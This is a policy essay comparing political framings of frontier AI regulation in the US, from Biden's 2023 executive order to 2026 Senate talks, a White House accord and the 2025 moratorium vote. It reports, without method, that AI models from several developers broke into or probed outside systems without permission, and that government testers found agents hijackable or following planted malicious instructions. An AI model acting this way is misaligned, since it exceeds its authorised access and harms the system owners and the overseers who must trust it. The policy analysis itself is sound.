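# Child safety, populist and consumer-protection arguments for regulating AI, compared with national security

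## What a frame is and how frames can be compared

Frontier AI regulation is the body of law that applies to developers of the most capable general-purpose AI models, such as those of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Its supporters worry mainly about rare but very large harms, such as a model helping someone build a biological weapon, carrying out a cyberattack with no human in charge, or escaping its developer's control. In 2023 this concern was near the top of the political agenda. OpenAI argued openly for licensing powerful models, and governments met in Britain for a summit on AI safety. By mid-2026, the US federal government was actively opposing state attempts to regulate such models, according to *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of nine regulatory frameworks by the Washington think tank CSIS. Three states, California, New York and Illinois, have passed laws anyway, according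 to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026).

Advocates can present the same AI bill as a defence against China, as protection for teenagers who confide in chatbots, as a check on Silicon Valley, as ordinary product law, or plainly as a precaution against catastrophe. Scholars of political communication call these frames. The choice of frame tends to affect who gets the blame, which agency takes charge and what kind of law results.

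### Entman's account

Robert Entman's *Framing* (1993) provides the most useful definition for comparing frames. To frame an issue is to pick out some features of a situation and make them more noticeable, to steer the audience towards a particular interpretation. A full frame includes a problem, a cause, a moral judgement and a remedy, though some frames lack one or more of these. Entman's example is the cold war frame in American news, in which the problem was a civil war abroad, the cause was communist rebels, the moral judgement was a condemnation of their atheistic aggression, and the remedy was US support for the other side.

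A frame's omissions matter as much as its contents. Entman illustrates this with an experiment by the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, who asked people to choose between two programmes against a disease expected to kill 600. When the first programme was described as certain to save 200 people, 72 percent chose it over a gamble, but only 22 percent did when it was described as certain to let 400 die. Entman also cites the debate before the 1991 Gulf War, in which American elites argued over whether to go to war immediately or try sanctions first, and left out negotiation between Iraq and Kuwait.

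Advocates tend to skip a caution in the same article. Finding a frame in a text does not show that it influenced anyone, since people bring their own settled ideas to what they read. An experiment on wording is also weak evidence of how a legislature will vote.

### Five frames for AI rules

In arguments about AI, Entman's "problem" corresponds to a victim, his "cause" to someone to blame, and his "remedy" to both an agency that acts and the legal instrument it uses.

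| Frame | Victim | Who is to blame | Who acts | Legal instrument |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| National security | The nation, its forces and its infrastructure | Foreign rivals, terrorists, thieves of AI models | Security and defence bodies, government testing centres | Executive orders, export controls, testing agreements |
| Child safety | Minors, above all those who use chatbots | Companies that put unsafe products in front of children | State attorneys general, courts | Age checks, child protection plans, injury lawsuits |
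| Populist | Workers, families, local communities | Large technology firms and their political allies | State legislatures, voters | State laws, resistance to federal override |
| Consumer protection | Buyers and users | Sellers who deceive or injure | Federal Trade Commission, state attorneys general, European market regulators | Bans on unfair and deceptive practices, product standards |
| Direct risk | The public at large | Developers who take too little care | Emergency-management agencies, specialised AI offices | Safety plans, incident reports, audits |

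The national security frame differs from the others because it puts most of the blame abroad. American developers then look like assets to protect, and the remedy can as easily be less regulation as more. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) documents how AI companies adopted the language of competition with China in their submissions to the White House. It argues that equating AI leadership with national security gives opponents "a nearly irresistible argument against meaningful regulation". Advocates who choose this frame are therefore using language that their opponents also use effectively.

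The child safety and populist frames are easiest to see in their advocates' own words. Angela Paxton, a Republican state senator in Texas and a former teacher, told Woolf in *How MAGA learned to love AI safety* that "we don't beta-test on our kids". In the same dispute, Steve Bannon, the right-wing broadcaster and former Trump adviser, objected to leaving "these tech bros" without regulation for a decade. Paxton is concerned with children as victims, and Texas's existing child protection law provides a remedy. Bannon blames the "tech bros". The populist frame assigns blame clearly but offers little remedy, which Entman's definition allows for, and it is much more useful for opposing a proposal than for drafting one.

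Consumer protection starts from powers that officials already have. Every state attorney general can act against unfair or deceptive business practices, and *Bipartisan Coalition of State AGs Oppose Federal Effort* (2025) predicts that they will use those powers on AI where they can. The direct-risk frame usually needs a new statute. Illinois Senate Democrats' *Edly-Allen’s landmark AI safety law to address catastrophic risks* illustrates its tone, quoting state senator Mary Edly-Allen, who wants safeguards in place "before a preventable catastrophe occurs".

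Child safety and consumer protection lead most naturally to harm-based rules, which apply once a product has injured or misled someone or is likely to, whereas the duties that frontier advocates want mostly apply before a model's release. The theory of liability and regulation helps to explain this mismatch. However, Arnold and Toner (2024), in *AI Regulation’s Champions Can Seize Common Ground—or Be Swept Aside*, listed audits, public tracking of incidents, disclosure and clear liability as measures that people worried about extinction and people worried about present-day harms could each support for their own reasons.

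### Frontier provisions, from weakest to strongest

A frontier provision is a legal duty aimed at the developers of the most capable models. Five kinds are common, and they can be ranked by how much control the developer gives up.

1. A published safety plan. California's SB 53, whose text AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) reproduces, requires large developers to write, follow and publish a document on how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks. The developer chooses the content, including the danger thresholds.

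2. Incident reporting. The developer must tell the state when something has gone badly wrong. SB 53 allows 15 days, or 24 hours where there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. For Illinois the sources disagree on the ordinary deadline: CSIS gives 15 days, while Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026), in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, give 72 hours. The second figure is probably right, since these lawyers wrote after the governor had signed the act and the CSIS analysis stops in June 2026.

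3. Whistleblower protection. Employees may take what they know to the authorities without retaliation, so the company no longer controls what the state learns. CSIS describes this as cheap and highly effective, yet New York's legislators dropped it from their RAISE Act before the final text.

4. An independent audit. Illinois is the first state to require one. From January 2028 an outside auditor must check each large developer's compliance every year, and the developer must publish a redacted copy of the result. Fines run to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. California's legislators put a similar duty into SB 53 in July 2025 and took it out again before passage. In September 2026 the state came back to the subject with laws that, as described in StateScoop's *Newsom signs legislation establishing framework for third party AI auditors* (2026), set up a framework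 for verification organisations and a registry of auditors.

5. A government power to block release. Senate negotiators were drafting one in September 2026, according to Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, with a right for the company to challenge the decision in federal court. They had published no text, and how much power the government would hold was still under discussion. A close relative is a ban written into the statute itself: New York's legislature passed a version of RAISE in June 2025 that, as Carnegie Endowment (2025) described it, would bar releases posing certain risks.

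This ranking is rough. A well-protected whistleblower inside a laboratory might reveal more than a timid auditor, and a plan with real penalties could be more binding than a reporting rule that nobody checks. But legislators seem to see a similar order, since the highest-ranked provisions tend to be dropped as a bill advances.

### Compute thresholds

A law about "the most capable models" must define which models those are. Most use a compute threshold, based on the number of arithmetic operations used in training. SB 53 covers models trained with more than 10^26 operations, counting later fine-tuning, and reserves its heavier duties, including the safety plan, for developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. The European Union's AI Act has a threshold of 10^25 for its strictest duties, a tenth of SB 53's, and its AI Office can also designate a smaller model.

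Capability would be the more natural test. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), for example, defines frontier AI as systems no more than a year behind the best on a broad set of benchmarks. But a developer cannot know in advance where that line will fall, because it moves whenever a competitor releases a better system. A developer can estimate the number of training operations before training starts, so *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) uses that number as an initial filter to select models for closer inspection.

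A compute threshold can miss models with frontier capability. *Beyond Training* (2026) lists four ways for a developer to reach that capability while staying below one: fine-tune a smaller model, reuse parts of existing models, expand a model, or use more computation when the model runs. No existing threshold counts the computation used when a model runs.

More models also cross the threshold each year. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) counted two models above 10^26 in April 2025 and forecast between 45 and 148 by the end of 2028. The current count is also uncertain. That paper reported about thirty public models above 10^25, but CSIS found only about eighteen in May 2026, using later estimates from the same research group, Epoch AI. SB 53 deals with this by requiring a state department to review the definitions every year.

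### Preemption and savings clauses

Most American frontier provisions are state laws, which Congress can displace because the Constitution's Supremacy Clause puts federal law above conflicting state law. *Federal Preemption* (Congressional Research Service, 2023) distinguishes two forms of this displacement, called preemption. Congress may state it expressly in a statute, or courts may infer it, for instance where federal rules are so complete that they leave no room for state ones, or where a state rule would frustrate the federal purpose.

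Preemption replaces state law with federal law, while a moratorium only suspends the states' authority for a time and need not put any standard in its place (Center for American Progress, 2025). The ten-year ban on enforcing state AI laws that the Senate struck out by 99 votes to 1 in July 2025 was a moratorium.

Bills that preempt state law usually contain exceptions. A savings clause lists the state laws that a federal statute leaves in force, and its effect depends heavily on its exact wording (Duke University, 2022). According to the Washington Legal Foundation (2026), a free-market legal group, the proposed Great American AI Act would for three years preempt state rules that specifically target the development of AI models. It would preserve state laws of general application and those on what happens after deployment.

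That clause favors some frames in the table over others. A state's deception law would survive, and so would most rules on how chatbots treat children. A duty to publish a safety plan for a model in development could be preempted. SB 53 would be a hard case because some of its duties apply to development and others to release, and courts would have to decide which are which. Morgan Lewis' *White House AI Framework Puts Federal Preemption at the Center* (2026) anticipates such disputes if Congress uses tailored savings clauses instead of one broad rule.

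### Reach and durability

Two measures make very different policies comparable. Reach combines the stage a frontier provision got to (introduced, passed by one chamber, enacted, in force, enforced) with the strength of the duty it imposed, taken from the five-step ranking above. A vetoed bill counts only as passed by one chamber. An executive order counts as enacted when the president signs it, but its strength is zero if it only invites companies to cooperate.

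It is better to report the two numbers separately than to multiply them. Multiplying would give a bill to block releases that died on the day it was introduced the same score as a safety-plan law that a court had enforced. *An Evaluation Framework for National AI Regulation* (2026), which scores whole national policies by set questions, similarly keeps its categories separate so that support for innovation cannot mask weak safety rules.

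Stage also has to be recorded separately for each provision, since provisions of the same act can take effect at different times. Illinois's governor signed its law on July 6, 2026. The act takes effect in January 2027, and the audit duty a year later. In December 2026 its reach is therefore "enacted, audit", even though no audits have yet been done under it.

A policy is durable if it kept its force after control of the government changed. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI was not durable, because Donald Trump revoked it on returning to office in January 2025. Its 10^26 threshold was more durable and became the reference point for most of the state bills. The durability of a law that has not yet been through a change of government is untested.

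An invented bill illustrates the scoring. Suppose a state senator introduces a Safe Companions Act and brings the parents of a boy harmed by a chatbot to the hearing. The bill requires chatbot companies to check users' ages. A second chapter requires developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations to publish a safety plan, report serious incidents and undergo a yearly audit. One chamber passes the whole bill, the other removes the audit, and the governor signs the version without it. The safety-plan duty takes effect immediately and the reporting duty a year later. Six months after the signing, the attorney general has brought no cases.

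| Provision | Strength | Stage |
|---|---|---|
| Age checks | Not a frontier provision | In force |
| Safety plan | 1 of 5 | In force |
| Incident reporting | 2 of 5 | Enacted |
| Independent audit | 4 of 5 | Passed by one chamber |

The child safety frame gets credit here for getting two frontier provisions into law, the stronger of which is incident reporting. The age checks add nothing to the score, regardless of their popularity. The act is durable if the next governor comes from the other party and leaves it alone, and officials continue to apply it. But if a new majority in Congress preempts state rules on model development and leaves those on children in place, the child safety frame and the age checks will survive, while the frontier chapter will not.

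### Limits of the method

The comparison rests on nine cases, which is too few to separate the effect of a frame from the other differences between them, and the cases are not independent. CSIS traces the similarities among frontier laws to a small circle of people. The same companies lobbied on most of them, and the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio backed California's vetoed SB 1047 before helping to lead the drafting of Europe's code of practice. The CSIS comparison also offers a rival explanation for success, since the most demanding state bills failed and the ones close to existing industry practice passed. If that fully explains the results, a modest bill would have passed under almost any frame.

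The second limit is that a frame does not determine a law's legal form, and the usual pairings in the table often do not hold. SB 53 is a direct-risk law by its stated purpose, but it sits in California's Business and Professions Code and forbids developers to make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, which is a consumer-protection rule applied to a different subject. Illinois sends its incident reports to an agency whose name includes "Homeland Security". Another Illinois bill, the *Artificial Intelligence Public Safety and Child Protection Transparency Act*, would have frontier developers and large chatbot providers publish the same kind of document, a "public safety and child protection plan". Counting that bill as a success or failure for child safety alone would attribute to one frame a result that involved two, so a case has to be coded twice, once for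 how its advocates argued and once for what the text requires.

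## Security framing in Washington, from the 2023 executive order to the 2026 accord

Most federal action on frontier AI since 2023 has relied on national security arguments, so their record is the natural baseline for judging the other arguments. In three years they have led to one binding requirement for developers, which lasted just under a year, and a series of voluntary arrangements.

### Executive Order 14110

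President Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on October 30, 2023. Much of it instructed federal agencies on subjects such as civil rights, workers and immigration, but Section 4.2 placed a duty on private companies. A president needs authority from Congress to do that, and Biden relied on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the government steer industry for national defence. The Act also allows officials to demand information from companies to assess the country's industrial base, and the order in effect treated frontier models as part of that base.

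The 2023 executive order covered "dual-use foundation models", meaning broad, general-purpose models that could pose a serious risk to security. It gave three examples of such risks: helping non-experts build chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, enabling powerful cyberattacks, and evading human control through deception. The security frame therefore included loss of control, the central concern of the direct-risk frame, from the start.

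Nobody could measure those abilities before training, so the order set an interim compute threshold of 10^26 operations, or 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequence data such as DNA. Anyone who acquired a computing cluster with a theoretical maximum of 10^20 operations per second also had to report it. At that speed, a cluster would reach 10^26 operations in about twelve days. Real clusters run well below their maximum, so a month is more realistic.

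Companies above the model threshold had to give the government four kinds of information:

- their current and planned training runs
- their defences against theft and tampering
- who held the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, and how they guarded them
- the results of red-team tests, in which people deliberately try to draw dangerous behaviour out of a model.

The reporting duty began 90 days after the executive order was signed. At the end of January 2024 the White House announced that the Commerce Department had used its powers to compel reports. In September 2024 the department's Bureau of Industry and Security proposed a rule that would have made the reports quarterly, but it never finalized the rule.

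This duty was weaker than its wartime legal basis suggests. Developers had to tell the government what their tests had found, but they did not have to fix anything or delay a release, and their reports were not public. The duty most resembles incident reporting, the second of the five steps in the ranking. It was stricter in one respect, because developers had to report before release, without waiting for an accident.

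Donald Trump revoked the 2023 order on January 20, 2025, his first day back in office. Three days later he signed another, directing agencies to review their actions under the old order and undo any that hindered American leadership in AI. The reporting duty ended at once because it had no other basis, and the proposed quarterly rule went no further, but the Defense Production Act did not change.

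Basing the reporting duty on national security did little to protect it. The 2024 Republican platform had promised to repeal the whole order, saying it hindered innovation and imposed "Radical Leftwing ideas" on the technology. Biden had put the duty in the same order as his policies on civil rights and labour, so his opponents never had to argue against the duty itself. A separate order on weapons risks might have lasted longer.

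### From the AI Safety Institute to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation

The Commerce Department announced the US AI Safety Institute in November 2023 and placed it inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal agency for measurement and technical standards. The institute had no power to give companies orders. In August 2024 it signed agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic that gave it access to their major new models before and after release. It and its British counterpart then tested Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1.

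The institute survived the revocation, though its first director, Elizabeth Kelly, left in February 2025. That June Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). He complained that officials had used censorship and regulation "under the guise of national security". Yet most of the tasks he gave it concerned security. CAISI was to make voluntary agreements with developers, lead unclassified evaluations of risks such as cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons, and examine foreign AI systems for back doors. It was also to resist what the department considered burdensome regulation of American technology by foreign governments.

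The centre therefore kept its testing function, but its name no longer included "safety" and its mandate was narrower. The Commerce Department's announcement gave no staff numbers, so it does not show how much of the original team remained. The agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic carried over, and in September 2025 each company published an account of its continuing work with the centre. OpenAI's account described two vulnerabilities that the centre's researchers had found in ChatGPT Agent, a product that operates a computer on the user's behalf. An attacker who combined them with another technique could take over the agent's session about half the time. OpenAI fixed the problem within one business day.

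Also in September 2025, CAISI published an evaluation of models from the Chinese company DeepSeek. It found that agents built on DeepSeek's most secure model were on average twelve times as likely as American frontier models to follow malicious instructions planted in their tasks. The centre criticised DeepSeek in public but helped an American company quietly. Both pieces of work are useful, but the contrast fits the tendency of security framing to put the blame abroad.

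The institute probably lasted because it demanded so little of the companies, which get free expert testing and can withdraw. In September 2026, Josh Hawley, a Republican senator from Missouri, was glad that the administration was doing some testing "informally" but wanted a firmer process so that it would continue, Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) reports. His bill with the Democrat Richard Blumenthal would create a testing programme in the Energy Department.

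### The Thune–Cruz–Klobuchar talks

In 2026, senators made the most ambitious attempt to turn the security frame into law. John Thune, the Republican majority leader, and Ted Cruz, the Republican chairman of the Commerce Committee, negotiated with Amy Klobuchar, a Democrat from Minnesota. Thune and Klobuchar had got a bill on AI innovation and accountability through committee in the previous Congress. Stan writes that Cruz described the new talks narrowly, as being about catastrophic risks involving biological or nuclear threats.

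The draft had three main parts. The first was a duty of care, which would require developers to design their products to prevent catastrophic risks. In tort law, a duty of care usually matters after an injury, when a court asks whether the defendant took reasonable precautions. But according to Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026), the senators were debating whether to let the commerce secretary request proof that a developer was taking reasonable steps. That power would let the secretary apply the duty before a product was deployed.

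The bill's second part was a power for the government to block the release of any model it judged unsafe, which is the top step of the ranking. The third was an override of state AI laws, which made the bill risky for supporters of frontier rules. If negotiators weakened the blocking power but kept the override, those supporters would lose the laws of California, New York and Illinois in exchange for a duty of care whose requirements were uncertain.

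The senators also disagreed about who would run the safety tests. Klobuchar insisted that developers work with government experts to verify and test their models. If the developer alone produces the evidence about whether a model is unsafe, the government will seldom have grounds to use a power to block it.

The bipartisan Senate talks on AI safety went from promising to stalled in less than three weeks. On September 10, the senators seemed likely to introduce a bill as early as the following week, according to *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* (Gold, 2026). A day later, *Disagreements reemerge in bipartisan AI safety talks* (Gold, 2026) reported disputes over how far the bill should go. John Barrasso, the second-ranking Republican in the Senate, did not expect a vote, and several senators told Roll Call that they had not discussed AI regulation in depth at their party's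 policy lunch on September 15. By September 29 the talks had stalled, and Cruz and Klobuchar both confirmed that the committee would not act before the election, according to *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026). Cruz said that any committee session on the bill would have to come in the lame duck, between the election and the start of the new Congress.

There is no public sign that the talks resumed after the election on November 3. Democrats won majorities in both chambers, including 56 of the 100 Senate seats, and what Congress will do about AI remains unclear, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026), published on December 1. If the senators do not pass a bill before the new Congress meets in January, they will have to start again, with Thune no longer controlling the Senate floor or Cruz the Commerce Committee.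 Maria Cantwell, the committee's senior Democrat and the obvious candidate to chair it, took no part in the September negotiations. She wants independent testing and opposes overriding state laws if the federal standard is weak. That probably makes the tests more likely to pass and the override less likely, although any bill still needs Trump's signature or enough votes to overcome a veto.

### The accord of September 29

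Trump hosted the heads of the largest AI companies at the White House on the day the standstill became public. Pressure on all of them had risen sharply that month. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had disclosed that their models had broken into or probed outside systems without permission, including US government websites in OpenAI's case (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*). These incidents seem especially well suited to a security argument for binding rules.

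The result was a one-page voluntary accord. Trump signed it with Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Sundar Pichai of Google, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Jensen Huang of Nvidia and Elon Musk of xAI. It lists four commitments:

1. Internal controls that monitor what a model can do and whether it behaves as intended.
2. An oversight team inside the company with enough authority to make sure that models do not "hack or access technical systems in unintended ways", in the words that The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026) quotes.
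3. An independent external auditor, who assesses whether the controls work.
4. An independent committee of the company's board, which reviews the reports of the internal and external reviewers.

On paper this resembles the fourth step of the ranking, an independent audit. Illinois backs its audit requirement with fines, but the White House announced no enforcement mechanism, as Duball notes in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*. Trump called the accord "morally binding" and spoke of naming about ten people to oversee it. The companies were already taking some of the steps or had already promised them, according to Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard (2026) in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*.

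The accord does include a statement that lawmakers might sensibly make its commitments compulsory later, as Rugaber and colleagues report. The signatories and officials read that line differently. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that Amodei stressed to reporters that the pact was only a start, while David Sacks, Trump's AI adviser, credited Trump's leadership with getting the companies to accept responsibility for safety. The accord could make later legislation easier, because a company that already employs an outside auditor has less reason to fight a law requiring one. But opponents of legislation can also cite the accord to argue that the problem is already being dealt with.

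Attempts to pass binding bills failed at about the same time. In September, Republican senators blocked two AI safety bills, including one for an AI Safety Board, that Democrats tried to pass by unanimous consent, a fast-track procedure that a single objection can stop. *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill* (Belmore, 2026) reported on October 1 that Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat and longtime member of the Intelligence Committee, promised to keep pushing his AI safety bill after a Republican objection. Two of his other bills, one of them on cybersecurity in health care, passed the Senate. The objection shows that Warner's security credentials and a month of hacking incidents did not make AI safety uncontroversial among Republicans, as hospital cybersecurity evidently was, though one objection is weak evidence of how the whole chamber would vote.

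Days later, Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force" led by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, with Vice President JD Vance and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent among its members, according to Carter's *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton* (2026). Clayton's appointment puts an intelligence official in charge of the subject, as one would expect under a security framing, but it does not by itself oblige developers to do anything.

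### What the frame offers

The best argument for the security frame is that some of the relevant knowledge is secret. Judging whether a chatbot's answer would help someone build a nuclear weapon requires knowing how such weapons work, and American law tightly restricts that knowledge. Anthropic therefore worked with the National Nuclear Security Administration, the part of the Energy Department that maintains the nuclear arsenal. The agency had expertise that a state attorney general or a jury could not have supplied. In August 2025 the two announced a classifier, a program that sorts harmless conversations about nuclear subjects from worrying ones, which was 96 percent accurate in preliminary tests.

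The security framing also attracts Republicans who are generally wary of regulation. Cruz and Thune were prepared to discuss a power to block releases. Nathaniel Moran, a Republican congressman from Texas, joined the Democrat Ted Lieu on a bill that would require a "kill switch" in powerful models and let the Department of Homeland Security order shutdowns. Thom Tillis, a retiring Republican senator, rejected Trump's description of the AI danger as a "hoax", though he wanted industry to write the first rules and Congress to codify some of them later. So far, this support has been limited to talks and bills.

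The third advantage is speed. Biden's reporting duty took effect three months after he signed the executive order. The accord came two weeks after House Speaker Mike Johnson said he and Trump were "summoning" the companies. Both were fast because the president could act without Congress, which is also why Trump could cancel the reporting duty in a day.

### The China argument

Johnson also gave the clearest example of how national security can be used to argue against regulation. At a press conference on September 15, 2026, he said that the companies could police themselves, and that the country could not have a moratorium on AI development "because then we will lose our edge to China". Trump made the same argument on the day of the accord. He described AI as a race with no second place and explained his reluctance to cooperate with Beijing by saying "we're leading". The United States and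 China had agreed the week before to set up a channel for handling AI incidents.

This objection is stronger than a complaint about rhetoric. If advanced models are a national asset in a contest with a rival, any duty that delays a release does some harm to security. A legislator can then agree that the models are dangerous and still vote against the duty. Advocates can reply that an American model is not an asset if it escapes control or a foreign government steals it. Amodei tried to combine the two positions after the White House meeting by saying that the country had to "win safely". But this accepts that winning comes first, and leaves the two sides disputing how much safety is compatible with winning, where opponents can again argue that delay harms security.

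The China argument works better for rules that restrict China than for rules that restrict American developers. In November 2026, a bipartisan push for tighter controls on chip exports gained strength, while the talks on domestic developers showed no sign of progress. The argument supports barring Nvidia from selling to a Chinese buyer, but not requiring OpenAI to delay a product, even if the delay would address a larger risk.

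Lori Trahan, a Democratic congresswoman from Massachusetts, raised a separate objection about secrecy. Her bill with the Republican Jay Obernolte would give the work to the Commerce Department so that it would be visible to the public "rather than buried inside the national security apparatus". Secrecy makes sense for the details of weapons, but if the test results are also secret, voters and independent researchers cannot tell whether the government is checking anything, and they have little information for judging a new president's decision to stop the checks.

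### Reach

| Measure | Strength if binding | Stage |
|---|---|---|
| Reports under Executive Order 14110 | about 2 of 5 | In force January 2024, ended January 2025 |
| Testing agreements with the institute and CAISI | 0, voluntary | Signed August 2024, still operating in September 2025 |
| Blocking power in the Senate talks | 5 of 5 | Never introduced, as far as is publicly known |
| White House accord | 0, voluntary | Signed September 2026 |

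The accord would score 4 if Congress turned its audit commitment into law. So far, the strongest measure the security framing has produced is a reporting requirement that was in force for 51 weeks.

Security arguments achieved little partly because President Trump opposed binding limits on American AI companies, whatever the argument for them. Child safety or consumer protection arguments for the same provisions might have fared no better. Security arguments had their best chance under Biden, who supported regulation, but even then they produced only requirements to report to the government, which Congress never wrote into law.

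## The Senate's 99–1 vote against a moratorium on state AI laws

In the summer of 2025, Republican leaders in Congress tried to suspend most state AI laws for ten years, citing mainly competition with China. Child safety groups, musicians, populist conservatives and state officials fought the plan, and on July 1 the Senate voted 99–1 to remove it. Mark Beall, who runs government affairs at the AI Policy Network, told Woolf it was the first time in recent memory he had seen the tech industry lose like that. But the contest was much closer than the 99–1 margin, and child safety was only one of several reasons for the result.

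### From the House ban to the broadband condition

On May 11, Brett Guthrie, the Kentucky Republican who chaired the House Energy and Commerce Committee, released his part of the party's budget bill. It barred states and local governments for ten years from enforcing any law "regulating artificial intelligence models, artificial intelligence systems, or automated decision systems", as quoted in Tech Policy Press' *US House Committee Advances 10-Year Moratorium on State AI Regulation*. Opponents on the committee tried and failed to remove the ban. Before the floor vote, Republicans limited it to systems in interstate commerce and exempted laws that carry criminal penalties. The House passed the bill 215–214 on May 22, according to IAPP's *Proposed moratorium on state-level AI regulation heads to US Senate*. Marjorie Taylor Greene, a Georgia Republican who voted for the bill, later said she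 had not known it contained the ban.

Republicans put the ban in a budget reconciliation bill because the Senate can pass one with a simple majority, so they needed no Democratic votes. Most other bills need 60 votes to overcome a filibuster. But the Byrd Rule keeps out provisions that mainly concern something other than the budget, according to Inside Privacy, a blog by lawyers at Covington. A plain ban on enforcing state laws neither raises nor spends money, so on June 5 Ted Cruz's Commerce Committee rewrote the ban as a condition on federal funds.

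The new text added $500 million to the Broadband Equity, Access, and Deployment program (BEAD), a $42.45 billion fund for extending internet access, and required states to pause their AI rules to qualify for the money. Cruz called the condition optional. Maria Cantwell, the committee's senior Democrat, argued in *Impacts of Section 0012 AI Moratorium Provisions on BEAD Funding* that it could apply to the whole program. The government had already committed the original money to the states, but the states had not yet paid it to the companies that would build the networks. Cantwell read the bill as freezing those payments until a state certified that it had paused its AI laws. Officials could also take money back and reissue it under the new conditions. On this reading, Utah, which already had AI disclosure laws, could lose its $317 million even if it never applied for the new money.

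The Senate parliamentarian, who advises on the chamber's rules, accepted the provision on June 27. By then the committee had specified that the condition would not cover all the BEAD money, according to Reason's *Senate Votes 99–1 To Remove AI Moratorium from 'Big, Beautiful Bill'*. Cantwell kept disputing this until the end. If she was right, Cruz was threatening rural broadband in states that his own party governed. His own reading weakened the threat, because an even split would have given each state about $10 million, and California and New York could have turned that down and kept their laws, leaving in place the patchwork he wanted to remove.

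### The Cruz–Blackburn compromise

Of the moratorium's opponents, Cruz worked hardest to win over Marsha Blackburn, a Republican senator from Tennessee. She had long campaigned for children's online safety, and her state's music industry had championed the ELVIS Act, a Tennessee law against using AI to copy an artist's voice without consent. Axios' *Blackburn pitched watered down state AI pause* (2025) describes her opening offer, which she circulated privately with Cruz, as a two-year pause that exempted existing state AI laws, civil torts and rules on children's online safety. On Sunday, June 29, the two senators agreed on a five-year pause.

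| | House bill, May | Senate Commerce text, June | Cruz–Blackburn text, June 29 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length | 10 years | 10 years | 5 years |
| Means of enforcement | Direct ban | Condition on broadband money | Condition on broadband money |
| Main exemptions | Laws with criminal penalties | Technology-neutral laws, such as general consumer protection | Laws on deceptive practices, child online safety, child sexual abuse material, and name, voice and likeness, subject to a burden test |

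The text listed child safety and likeness laws as examples of "generally applicable" laws, but exempted them only if they dealt with AI "without undue or disproportionate burden". An ordinary fraud statute would pass this test easily, since it treats a company selling a chatbot like any other seller. The ELVIS Act probably would not. Arnold and Bullock (2025), in *The AI Moratorium*, a commentary for the Institute for Law & AI, pointed out that the act is aimed almost exclusively at AI and that AI companies would bear almost all of its effects. Most laws that states wrote in response to problems created by AI would probably fail for the same reason. For example, New York was considering requiring chatbot companies to refer suicidal users to a hotline, which would burden AI disproportionately because nobody else would have to comply.

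The clause might also have covered much older laws, such as Arkansas's ban on automated telemarketing calls, in force since 1981. Cantwell's staff argued in the Senate Commerce Committee's *Ranking Member Cantwell Says Blackburn-Cruz AI Moratorium Amendment Does Nothing to Protect* that such laws would lose their protection because they treat automated dialing differently from dialing by a person.

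Grammatically, the burden test could apply to every law on the list or only to the last item, common law, meaning the judge-made rules behind most injury lawsuits. Arnold and Bullock thought it covered the whole list, partly because of a comma and partly because common law is so general that it seldom singles out AI. That reading endangered the child safety statutes. The narrower reading would still have given chatbot makers a new defence against parents who sued them. The AFL-CIO, the main federation of American unions, warned that the test would make even long-standing common law unenforceable against AI abuses where the burden on companies was too great.

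Companies could have benefited from these arguments even if they lost in court. Arnold and Bullock expected that anyone facing enforcement could sue to stop it, and a state might spend much of the five years defending a law in court that it eventually kept.

Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, who had first proposed a moratorium in 2024, rejected this reading. In *The Blackburn-Cruz AI Regulatory Pause Compromise Offers a Path Forward*, he argued that the new wording only clarified an existing exemption, and that states would stretch it to pass AI rules under other names. Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, another supporter, also thought the compromise made Blackburn's favoured laws safer. Thierer may be right about future laws, which states could draft in neutral terms, but that would not have helped existing laws that named AI.

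Frontier provisions would have fared worse than the ELVIS Act or the chatbot bills. A duty to publish a safety plan applies only to developers of AI models, and it was not among the examples. Even if well drafted, the compromise would have protected children and singers but suspended frontier rules in every state that accepted the money.

The deal lasted about a day. Bannon and others contacted Blackburn's office in outrage, and Common Sense Media, a children's advocacy group, objected that the senators had not consulted it on the new text. Late on Monday Blackburn withdrew, saying the provision could let large technology firms "exploit kids, creators, and conservatives". She then joined Cantwell, Ed Markey and the Maine Republican Susan Collins in offering an amendment to strike the whole section. The Senate voted on the amendment some time after 4 a.m. on Tuesday, as Brown and O'Brien reported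 in *Senate pulls AI regulatory ban from GOP bill after complaints from states* (2025). Only Thom Tillis of North Carolina voted no. The rest of the budget bill passed the Senate 51–50, and Trump signed it on July 4.

### The opponents and their arguments

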